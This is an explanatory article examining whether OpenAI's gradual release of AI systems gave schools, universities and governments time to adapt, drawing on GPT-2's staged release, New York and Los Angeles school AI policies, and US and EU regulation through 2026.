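# Did society and institutions adapt as AI was released gradually?

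## What did OpenAI say gradual release would do, and how can that be tested?

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's strategy of releasing successively more capable AI systems to the public and learning from each release. OpenAI, the American company that launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, has defended the strategy partly by arguing that users find faults that laboratory tests miss. It has also argued that gradual release gives society and its institutions time to adjust, which is called the adaptation claim here. Judging this claim requires asking whether institutions adapted and, if they did, whether gradual release was the reason. A school system or a legislature might have changed its rules just as fast, or faster, if the technology had arrived some other way.

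### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The strategy goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI initially withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) uses GPT-2 as its example of staged release, in which a developer leaves time between stages to watch for misuse and study possible harms.

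Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) gave an early form of the adaptation claim in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the report that accompanied the last stage. They hoped that the nine months had given researchers a chance to reduce misuse and the public time to grow slightly more suspicious of what it read. Whether the public did so is unknown. A survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University compared how credible people found text from the different model sizes, but it did not measure whether readers grew warier over the year.

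OpenAI next deployed GPT-3 and the code-writing model Codex, using an approach it called "continuous iteration". It then released ChatGPT, which was free to use and built on a model from a series that had finished training in early 2022. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as the latest step in iterative deployment and asked users to report its faults, but did not mention society needing time to adapt. The method had also changed since 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI had trained the largest GPT-2 before the first stage, so outside partners could study it while the public had only the smaller versions. With ChatGPT and its successors, each stage was a new system.

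### Four promises and a condition

The full argument came in February 2023, when OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term there for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one, and gave reasons that amount to four separate promises:

- People, policymakers and institutions would have time to understand the systems and to experience their benefits and downsides at first hand.
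- The economy would have time to adapt.
- Policymakers would have time to put regulation in place.
- People would collectively work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

Some of these promises are harder to keep than others. People gain experience almost automatically once millions of them have a chatbot. Economic adjustment and regulation depend on employers, legislatures and courts, none of which OpenAI controls. The promise about low stakes has a deadline, because a wise decision made after the stakes have risen would not fulfill it.

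Taken literally, OpenAI's claim was only that gradual release would provide time. That is almost certain to be true, because some time passes between any two releases. It is more useful to test the stronger claim that institutions used the time well, and would have had less of it, or used it worse, under another release strategy.

OpenAI also said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. Its examples of harms were help for malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and the acceleration of an unsafe race between developers. It did not specify a threshold or measurement that would trigger the change. The potential for a race complicates the claim that gradual release gives society time to adapt, because a release that prompts competitors to move faster takes away some of that time. Elsewhere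 in the same document, OpenAI allowed that slowing down might be needed to give society enough time, even if the technical safety problems did not require it.

### How the claim developed

In *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023), OpenAI wrote that society "must have time to update and adjust". It added that people had already been brought into the discussion more effectively because they had first-hand experience of AI. OpenAI offered no evidence there for this causal claim. A month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the US Senate.

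Altman was less sure by March 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he contrasted OpenAI's approach with building in secret until GPT-5, and said that people and institutions need time to think about governance before they have to rush a decision. Fridman remarked that progress still seemed to come in leaps from the outside. Altman agreed, saying that the goal was to avoid "shock updates to the world" but "I think we're somehow missing the mark". He suggested that OpenAI should perhaps release even more gradually, though he did not know what that would mean in practice.

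A year later, OpenAI made a more theoretical case for the strategy in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). It described AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and said the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an older view, in which AGI would arrive in a single jump and developers had to practise for that moment. It said it might still make exceptions where risks became unacceptable, by restricting a model to trusted users or by releasing tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

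Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in the GPT-2 decision and disputed this history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported that Brundage called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each stage. Brundage wrote that none of this rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he thought the retelling cast concerns as alarmist and implied that only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could justify holding a model back.

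The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the history. In its May 2019 update, OpenAI said staged release was meant to let people assess the models, discuss their implications for society and evaluate the effects of each stage. It made a similar argument in 2023. Altman later agreed in part. In *Our principles* (2026), he called the worry over GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. It is hard to establish that the worry was misplaced, because one would expect little visible misuse whether the caution was needless or effective. When OpenAI released the largest version in November 2019, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

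Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan about a more practical difficulty. He said iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, but some of OpenAI's new systems might differ a great deal from earlier ones. If so, lessons from one release may be poor preparation for the next.

In November 2025, OpenAI itself described the gap between what AI could do and how most people were using it as "immense", though this was a gap in use rather than in safeguards. *AI progress and recommendations* said that within a few years AI had gone from software tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take more than an hour. It then described two possibilities. If AI developed like earlier technologies, society would have a chance to adapt and the usual tools of public policy should work. If superintelligence (AI far beyond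 human ability) arrived at an unprecedented speed, society might not be able to adapt in the normal way, and typical regulation might not do much either. The second possibility seriously qualifies OpenAI's 2023 argument that gradual release would leave time for regulation.

In April 2026 Altman restated the claim but put more weight on deliberate effort. He wrote that society has to contend with each new level of capability, and that society and technology co-evolve, which "requires time". He now made iterative deployment part of a wider aim of "resilience", which would include defences against new pathogens and using AI to secure critical software. He also expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. That November OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

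### Awareness, adoption and adaptation

Much of the evidence that people offer for adaptation is actually evidence of awareness or adoption. Awareness means knowing what AI can do. ChatGPT clearly produced it, and Altman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that when it arrived, "a lot of the world went from not believing to believing". Adoption means that people or organisations use AI, whether or not any rule, training or practice has changed. In the same interview, Altman gave the example of users, mostly younger, who start any knowledge work by opening the chatbot.

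Adaptation means changes in rules, training, practices or defences that reduce AI's harms or secure its benefits. Software security is a recent example. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, wrote that frontier models (the most capable at the time) had found critical flaws in core internet infrastructure. He said people were disclosing these flaws as part of an urgent effort to strengthen software worldwide. Disclosure is only the first step in adapting, and users are safer once someone has fixed the software and they have installed the fix.

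The gap that OpenAI called immense in 2025 is mainly a gap in adoption. Closing it would not show that society and institutions had adapted, and might leave institutions even further behind people's reliance on AI.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm that society can expect from an AI capability once it has spread to a certain extent. The definition takes as given which systems exist and who can get them, and covers what everyone else can do. The paper describes harm as the result of a chain of events: a developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Measures aimed at the first two steps, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, change the capability or its spread. Measures aimed at the later steps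 are adaptation, and they come in three kinds.

| Kind of measure | What it reduces | Against AI-written phishing emails | Against AI-made election propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Harmful use | Make staff contact details harder to find | Criminalise election interference |
| Defence | The first harm from that use | Train staff to recognise phishing; restrict access to sensitive files | Run public awareness campaigns; verify where images and video came from |
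| Remedy | The damage that follows | Keep some false documents on the servers to mislead thieves | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the vote |

Bernardi and colleagues gave these examples to illustrate the categories and did not argue that these particular measures would work. They use "resilience" to mean society's capacity to adapt, which consists of repeating three steps: identify and assess the risks, identify and assess possible responses, then carry out the suitable responses and measure their effects. They warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can complete this cycle, and that even a short delay may allow some permanent damage. Their framework covers only harms, so it needs a supplement for questions about benefits, such as whether a school benefited from AI.

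Staged release is on the capability side of this scheme because it controls how a system spreads. Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt. It may therefore help cause adaptation, but it isn't adaptation itself, since a company can release its models gradually without anyone else adapting.

### What a fair test needs

Testing the adaptation claim requires a measurable response, such as a rule in force or the share of staff with training, and evidence that the response works, since a rule that nobody follows reduces no harm. It also requires measuring the institutional lag, which is the time between a capability reaching the public and an institution having a working response to it, not just announcing one. If a stronger system arrives before the response is working, the response may address a problem that has already changed.

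The GPT-2 release allows a small test of these measures. One hoped-for defence was software that could tell machine-written text from human writing. In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. By November, nine months after the first release, it had built one that detected about 95% of the largest model's output, but judged that rate too low for the detector to be used alone.

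The hardest requirement is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. There is a decent argument that staging GPT-2's release helped. In May 2019 OpenAI published text samples from all four sizes of the model. This let researchers study the largest one's writing six months before the public could download it, a head start they would not have had with a sudden release.

Holding GPT-2 back for longer might have given society more time to adapt, but only if other developers had waited too. By August 2019, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model five times as large. A developer can also lose control of its release schedule. In 2022, the company Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the model's weights (the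 file that lets anyone run it) leaked 12 days later.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and stronger systems later, so there is no direct way to compare this with what would have happened if it had waited until schools and regulators were ready, or had worked in secret and then released GPT-5 without warning. Indirect evidence would support OpenAI's claim if officials traced their decisions to their own use of early systems, or if rules written for one model kept working for the next. It would weaken the claim if institutions started over with each release, or acted only after harm had occurred.

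A quick reaction to ChatGPT is, on its own, weak evidence about whether gradual release helped institutions adapt. OpenAI saw the launch as one more step in a gradual series, but much of the public had not heard of the technology before. An institution that changed its rules in early 2023 may have been using the time that gradual release provided, or it may have been responding to a shock.

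## Did schools and universities adapt to ChatGPT?

American schools began using ChatGPT and its successors much faster than they wrote rules or trained staff. The country's two largest school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, blocked ChatGPT within about five weeks of its release and began to relax their positions during 2023. In September 2026, they returned to broad restrictions, this time on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request. Whether the new restrictions count as adaptation depends partly on what the districts had learned since first blocking ChatGPT.

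### New York City blocks ChatGPT, then welcomes it

In the first week of January 2023, New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks, citing student cheating. It added ChatGPT to a list of restricted websites that already included Netflix and YouTube. The city acted quickly, but the block didn't cover phones or computers at home. In *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?*, Klein (2023) quoted an assessment specialist who called the block a "knee-jerk reaction".

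New York City reversed its policy on ChatGPT in schools in May 2023. David Banks, then chancellor of the city's school system, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for students and teachers, and that students would need to understand it in their lives and work. He also said the technology had caught the district off guard. *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (Klein, 2023) reports that Banks's team had seen teachers at a middle school in Queens use ChatGPT to debate the ethics of AI, check the accuracy of its answers and plan lessons.

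This is some of the better evidence for OpenAI's claim, because officials changed a decision after seeing how their own staff used an early system. But they mainly used what they learned to permit AI, which helped adoption. Banks promised support for teachers and the city set up an AI policy office, but schools waited almost three more years for citywide guidance on classroom use.

### The guidance of March 2026

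That guidance came on March 24, 2026, when New York City Public Schools (2026) published a "traffic light" framework. Green uses included brainstorming, scheduling and drafting routine messages. The city prohibited red uses, including grading, counseling, monitoring behavior and writing support plans for students with disabilities. Student research and creative projects were yellow, so principals and teachers had to decide case by case. The city had spent a year drafting the framework with an internal task force, a data privacy group and an advisory council of educators, academics and industry leaders. It invited comments until May 8.

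Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs* called this the district's first real help with decisions about AI in the classroom, more than three years after the block. Officials still had not finished separate rules for different ages, a public list of approved tools, or advice on designing lessons so that AI supports students' thinking instead of replacing it. The city put each AI tool through a ten-step privacy review before schools could use it, but officials conceded that the review did not test for bias or for effectiveness in the classroom.

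Several school and community boards had already called for a moratorium. In *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson asked the city to sign no new contracts for AI products and to pause the products students were using, including those built into the curriculum. Protesters took the petition to City Hall with more than 2,200 signatures, Bamberger reported in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*. A majority of the City Council also endorsed a pause.

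New York City's March guidelines barred AI from grading and discipline but left most student use to individual teachers. Chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. The city put the guidance on hold and stopped buying software over the summer. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, credits parents with forcing the city to act, but goes too far in saying that the guidelines restricted nothing.

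### The pause of September 2026

On September 2, eight days before the start of term, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Samuels announced a pause for the 2026–27 school year. It applies to nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of the system, according to NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The rules differ by group:

- **Up to eighth grade (about age 13):** students may not use generative AI software at school. The city makes exceptions for assistive technology for students with disabilities and for tools that students learning English need.
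- **High school:** every student takes two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and its risks. Up to 50,000 may also join one of five supervised pilots, and students on career courses may use AI under supervision.
- **All grades:** the city prohibits companion chatbots, which offer emotional support.
- **Teachers:** they may still use AI to plan lessons and do administrative work, but not to grade students or decide whether they move up a year.

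The city also said it would switch off the AI features in about 38 programs that schools were already using, and drop any program whose AI it could not switch off.

Campaigners had asked for two years, but Mamdani said one year would let the city evaluate the policy and then extend or amend it (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). On enforcement, he said the city trusted principals, superintendents and teachers to follow the rules. When a reporter pointed out that students were using AI at home to cheat, Samuels said the city would keep supporting teachers but did not announce a new way to deal with the cheating.

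Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that the city had not named the 38 programs and had admitted it had little hard data on how much AI its schools used, so it will be difficult to tell what the pause changed. ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026) reported that Michael Mulgrew, the president of the city's teachers' union, wanted the city to demand safeguards from suppliers when it buys software, so that teachers would not have to work out afterward whether a product complied.

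### Los Angeles acts without its board

The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, before New York did, and by August 2023 its superintendent was considering a more permissive policy. In March 2024 the district launched Ed, an AI-assisted learning platform, which later failed. The district then let students aged 13 or over use approved AI tools if they had completed lessons on digital citizenship and reviewed the district's rules, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive.

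On the same day as New York's announcement, Los Angeles officials revealed that they had ended this access for all of their roughly 378,000 students for 2026–27. Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that senior administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a June school board vote to limit screen time. Board members learned of the change at a committee meeting. One of them, Kelly Gonez, had thought the previous year's policy was still in force. Parents from Schools Beyond Screens, a group that had campaigned for the screen-time limits, had come to the meeting to ask for a moratorium and learned there that one was already in place.

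The restriction covers only district-owned devices, and teachers can still use AI on them. The district has no policy on what students do with their own devices, although it can track activity on a school account. The committee is due to recommend a longer-term policy by the end of the school year.

### Teachers and students moved first

National surveys show that, as in New York, widespread use came before rules. In spring 2024, RAND, an American research organization, surveyed English, mathematics and science teachers about their use of AI in planning or teaching that year. Kaufman, Woo and colleagues report in *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* that a quarter of the teachers had used AI tools. RAND's definition of AI included adaptive learning software and voice assistants such as Amazon Alexa, so the figure may overstate the use of chatbots.

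By spring 2025 the share had risen to 53%, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds*, and 54% of students said they used AI for schoolwork. Education Week's surveys found similar growth among teachers, from 34% in December 2023 to 61% in July 2025, as Langreo (2026) noted in *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem*.

In a national survey of more than 1,200 principals, the share of schools where teachers used generative AI rose from 6% in 2022 to 90% by 2025. This is compatible with RAND's lower figure for individual teachers, because a school may count even if only some of its teachers use AI. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four in five American high school and college students use AI for schoolwork, citing the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an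 annual survey of the field.

The evidence on rules and training is harder to compare, because each survey asked about something different.

| Period and source | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024, Kaufman and colleagues | 3,631 principals | Any policy or guidance on AI from the school or district | 18% had some |
| 2024–25, Route Fifty on RAND's surveys | Teachers | Policy or guidance on AI and academic integrity | Under 40% had some, and most of them called it limited |
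| 2025, national survey of principals | Over 1,200 principals | Written AI policy; training for teachers | Most had no written policy; 64% of schools had offered training |
| February–March 2026, Langreo on a Gallup/Walton Family Foundation survey | 2,069 teachers | Formal guidance on using AI in their own work | 82% had none |
| 2026 AI Index, Constantin | Teachers, for the question on clarity | Whether middle and high schools had an AI policy, and whether it was clear | Half of schools had one; 6% of teachers in those schools called it clear |

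A school that bans AI-written essays but gives no advice on using AI for lesson planning could count as having a policy in one survey and no guidance in another. In the Gallup survey, 48% of teachers had received only informal guidance, and 34% had received no guidance.

The answer also depends on who is asked. A district official may count a rule from the day the district adopts it, while a teacher can count it only after hearing of it and finding that it covers the task at hand. In an extreme case, a survey of Los Angeles administrators in late August 2026 could have recorded a complete ban on student use while members of the school board believed that older students still had access. Counting district policies therefore tends to overstate adaptation, because adaptation requires people in classrooms to know the rules and change what they do. Students also have trouble knowing the rules,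 and Constantin reported that 47% had wanted to use AI for a task but were unsure whether they were allowed to.

Part of the delay comes from institutions waiting for one another. Nick McGurk, an assistant principal in Streator, Illinois, told Langreo that the district preferred to wait for state and perhaps federal guidance, because it might otherwise have to redo its policy. Illinois had published no guidance by May 2026. In Louisiana, where the state had issued guidance in August 2024, a principal said clear rules let teachers decide whether to use AI without first asking permission. That is one person's experience, but it suggests a useful response was possible within 21 months of ChatGPT's release. Ohio has since passed a law requiring every district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, and by May 2026 at least seven states had such a requirement.

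Schools with fewer resources have waited longer. In RAND's 2024 survey, 13% of principals in the poorest schools (where at least three-quarters of students qualify for free or reduced-price lunches) reported any guidance, compared with 25% in the richest (where fewer than a quarter do). In the national survey of principals, schools with more disadvantaged students also scored lower on a combined measure of policies, training, guidance and tools. School district size accounted for more than a third of that gap, more than spending per student did. Large districts may be able to assign staff to AI policy when small ones cannot. If so, extra time alone would not help small districts much.

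### Universities and the limits of detection

University students have taken up AI at least as readily. Constantin reported that 95% of those surveyed in Indonesia in 2025 used generative AI, compared with 89% in Australia, 84% in Canada, and 67% in both the United Kingdom and the United States. Worldwide, 56% of university students said they used it to understand concepts, 52% for research, and 38% to edit essays.

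These figures measure adoption, whereas adapting would mean that universities could again tell what their students know. They could do this by detecting AI-written work or by setting work that students must do without AI, such as supervised or oral exams. Detection is less disruptive because essays can stay as they are, but even a small error rate is a serious problem. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, a university that checks 50,000 of them will cast suspicion on 500. OpenAI had also judged its GPT-2 detector too inaccurate to rely on alone.

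Students can also make detection harder. Blume mentions AI tools that add a few mistakes or current slang to make a paper look like a student's own work. Much of what students do with AI also leaves little to detect, such as asking a chatbot to explain a concept or suggest sources and then writing the essay unaided. Universities still have to decide whether to allow that kind of help.

### What is known about learning

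Schools have had to set these rules without much evidence on whether AI helps students learn. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) described the research as mixed, with some studies finding that personalized AI tutors can improve learning and others linking AI help with essays to weaker critical thinking. In one study Constantin cited, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that people writing with AI showed lower brain engagement and did worse once they lost the tool. Brain engagement is only an indirect sign of learning. The drop in performance is more worrying, although it concerns one kind of task.

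Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* refers to a growing body of evidence on AI that students use directly. There was little to begin with, and Gaines (2026), in *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy*, still called research on how AI can help students "extremely limited". In the national survey, 25% of principals said AI had improved learning at their school and 30% said it had not, but these are opinions, not test results.

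Mamdani justified New York's pause by saying that the only studies he had seen showing benefits for elementary and middle school students were sponsored by companies that stood to profit. A lack of independent evidence is a reason for caution, but it does not show that AI harms younger children. The pause may not settle how AI affects them, because the city's pilots are all in high schools. The pilots could show whether a writing tool helps 16-year-olds, but not whether a reading tutor helps seven-year-olds. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* promises only a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots, along with recommendations from a coalition of students, parents, educators and experts in April 2027.

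### An informed correction or a return to the start?

One reading of the 2026 bans is that three years of experience produced better rules. New York's policy is much more specific than its 2023 block, separating younger students from older ones, students from teachers, and chatbots from tools with a specific teaching purpose. The reasoning has also shifted from cheating to whether children miss the effort through which they learn. Some of the pressure came from parents. Lincoln Restler, a city council member, said dozens had complained the year before that their children were learning to read by talking to AI programs. The policy also has an end date, which gives the city a reason to look at the results.

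The other reading is that the districts had returned to where they started. In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, Klein (2026) called New York's decision "yet another about-face" under a new mayor and chancellor. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education technology nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that it felt like a "knee-jerk reaction". The city had faced the same criticism in January 2023 and accepted it that May. Brizard also warned that children from richer families would still learn to use AI while poorer children would not. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group that wanted stronger limits, thought the policy would barely change conditions in schools. Like the 2023 block, the policy has little effect on AI use at home.

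Blocking AI has also become harder. In early 2023 a district could restrict one website, but companies have since built AI into ordinary classroom software. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reported that a full ban is technically very difficult. In November 2026 the Los Angeles school district was reviewing Google's announcement that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). A district that had banned AI for students might then have to weaken its ban or give up a basic research tool.

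The first reading fits New York better, at least in how it designed its policy. Los Angeles is closer to the second. Its earlier rule distinguished between students by age and training, and it replaced that rule with a block on all students without a public decision by its board. At the end of 2026, both cities' responses were still too new to know whether they worked.

Gradual release also may not have contributed much. As OpenAI's argument would predict, parents and officials did learn from AI that companies had already put into classrooms, but they learned after children had been using it and before the city had a list of the products involved. They also drew on experience with phones. State senator Jabari Brisport, a former mathematics teacher, contrasted the AI policy with New York State's school phone ban, which legislators passed only after more than a decade of research on the harms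 of smartphones and social media. He was glad that the city had not waited as long this time. This suggests that the 2026 pause was partly a lesson from phones, which schools could have applied to AI however OpenAI had released its models.

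## Did governments put working rules in place?

Governments reacted to ChatGPT within months, but few of those reactions had become working rules by December 2026. The European Union had imposed binding duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks), but had postponed much of the rest of its AI Act. The United States had no federal law on the safety of frontier models. Its presidents relied on executive orders and voluntary commitments, while California and New York passed their own laws.

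### What Altman asked Congress for

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and spoken by an AI clone of his voice. The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). His remark is direct evidence that ChatGPT's release put AI on the Senate's agenda.

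Altman repeated OpenAI's argument that gradual release gives institutions time to adjust. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed three:

- A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the license away.
- The government would set safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release. One would check whether the model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.
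- Independent experts would audit whether models met those standards.

Congress had made none of these federal law by December 2026. But Altman had told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for the models of the day. He suggested to Senator Jon Ossoff that the threshold might be a model that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. The lack of a licensing agency in 2023 was therefore consistent with his advice. The continued lack of one is harder to reconcile with it, because in June 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that the most advanced models can create risks related to cyber, biological and nuclear weapons.

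After the hearing, Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (October 2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* that Congress had yet to pass a law dealing with AI. That is true of frontier models but slightly too broad for AI in general, because the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones.

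Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate negotiators had a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

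### What OpenAI wanted from regulators

In June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The company opposed treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, which would have brought them under the strictest duties in the draft AI Act. The version the European Parliament adopted that June did not classify these systems as high-risk, but it gave their makers a separate list of duties.

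OpenAI told Time that EU policymakers had asked for an overview of how it deployed its systems safely. It also said that the draft had changed substantially since then and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Its position on the draft is defensible, since a high-risk label on a general-purpose model would cover harmless uses as well as dangerous ones. But OpenAI's account of gradual release as a way to give lawmakers time to regulate is incomplete, because the company was also trying to influence how they used that time.

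Altman put more weight on speed when he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". When Senator Ted Cruz asked about a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior government approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous". This is in tension with his 2023 proposal for licenses and mandatory tests before release, but the two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Cruz was asking about a broad system and Altman had proposed one only for models above a threshold.

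By June 2026 OpenAI wanted Congress to require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models. It also wanted the center to build up a field of independent assessors. OpenAI supported overriding state laws on the same risks once a federal framework was in place. It kept the 2023 proposals for testing and outside assessment but did not repeat the call for a license. In October, Altman said society should "accept bounded risks" in exchange for AI's benefits, but not catastrophic risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a regulator that could block or reverse a release, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

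### How ChatGPT changed the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. Its draft sorted AI systems mainly by use. It would ban a few uses, put strict duties on high-risk ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and leave most others alone. It had no separate duties for general-purpose models.

EU governments noticed this gap before ChatGPT came out. Slovenia, which then chaired their negotiations, suggested a provision on general-purpose AI in November 2021. The governments adopted a joint position covering such systems on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for it to have shaped the text. ChatGPT then made the subject far more urgent. The Parliament added duties for the makers of large models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the final rules that December.

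The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

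The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties start in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing several of the dates through a "digital omnibus", a law that amends other laws. The Commission wanted the duties for high-risk systems to start once technical standards were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the member governments agreed on fixed dates instead.

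| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with a new ban added |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; two years later for models already on the market | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market; unchanged for new ones |
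| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Council, which represents EU governments, gave final approval to the AI simplification regulation on June 29, 2026, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the regulation's publication to July 24, and it took effect three days later. It postponed the EU's main duties for high-risk AI less than a week before they were due to start.

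The omnibus did not loosen the rules for general-purpose models, as HaystackID, a legal services company, pointed out. But it extended exemptions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones and narrowed the definition of some high-risk systems. It also strengthened the Act in places, banning AI tools for making sexual deepfakes and child abuse material and giving the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new deadline for marking AI-generated content passed in early December 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

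### American orders and promises

In early May 2023, Altman and other technology executives went to the White House because of concern about AI's effects on society. That July, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration to test models before release, partly with independent experts, share information about risks, protect model weights and develop ways of marking AI-made content. The commitments gave the government no way to penalize a company that broke them.

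President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It used a Korean War-era defense production law to require developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the results of safety tests. Most of its other instructions went to federal agencies, which had to write testing guidance and manage their own use of AI. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying mainly to government. The order came 11 months after ChatGPT's release, much sooner than the EU's duties for general-purpose models. President Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

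Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which the House Science Committee (2026) cites as a basis for later policy. In July 2025 the White House released an AI Action Plan and three more orders. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the orders required agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy and neutrality, sped up data center construction and promoted AI exports. A December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. None of these measures replaced the duty to report safety tests.

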